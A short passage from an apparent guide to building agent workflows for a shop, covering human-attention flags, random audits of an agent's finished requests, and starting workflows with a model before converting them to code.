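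The shop can give Intake a field for anything that needs a human's attention, and code can guarantee that a human sees every request with that field filled in. But Intake may not always fill it in when it should, so staff could read a random sample of finished requests to find out what it misses. If 1% of all finished requests contain a missed warning, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one.

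Another approach is to let a model run new workflows until their usual cases become clear. The engineer in *Building an internal agent* starts every workflow this way and moves it into code only if the model proves too unreliable or slow. Claude Code could almost always turn a workflow's prompt into a working script on the first attempt. Starting with a model suits a chat channel, where a wrong mark on a message is easy to remove. A shop could develop its refund workflow the same way, as long as the gate was in place before the first payment.
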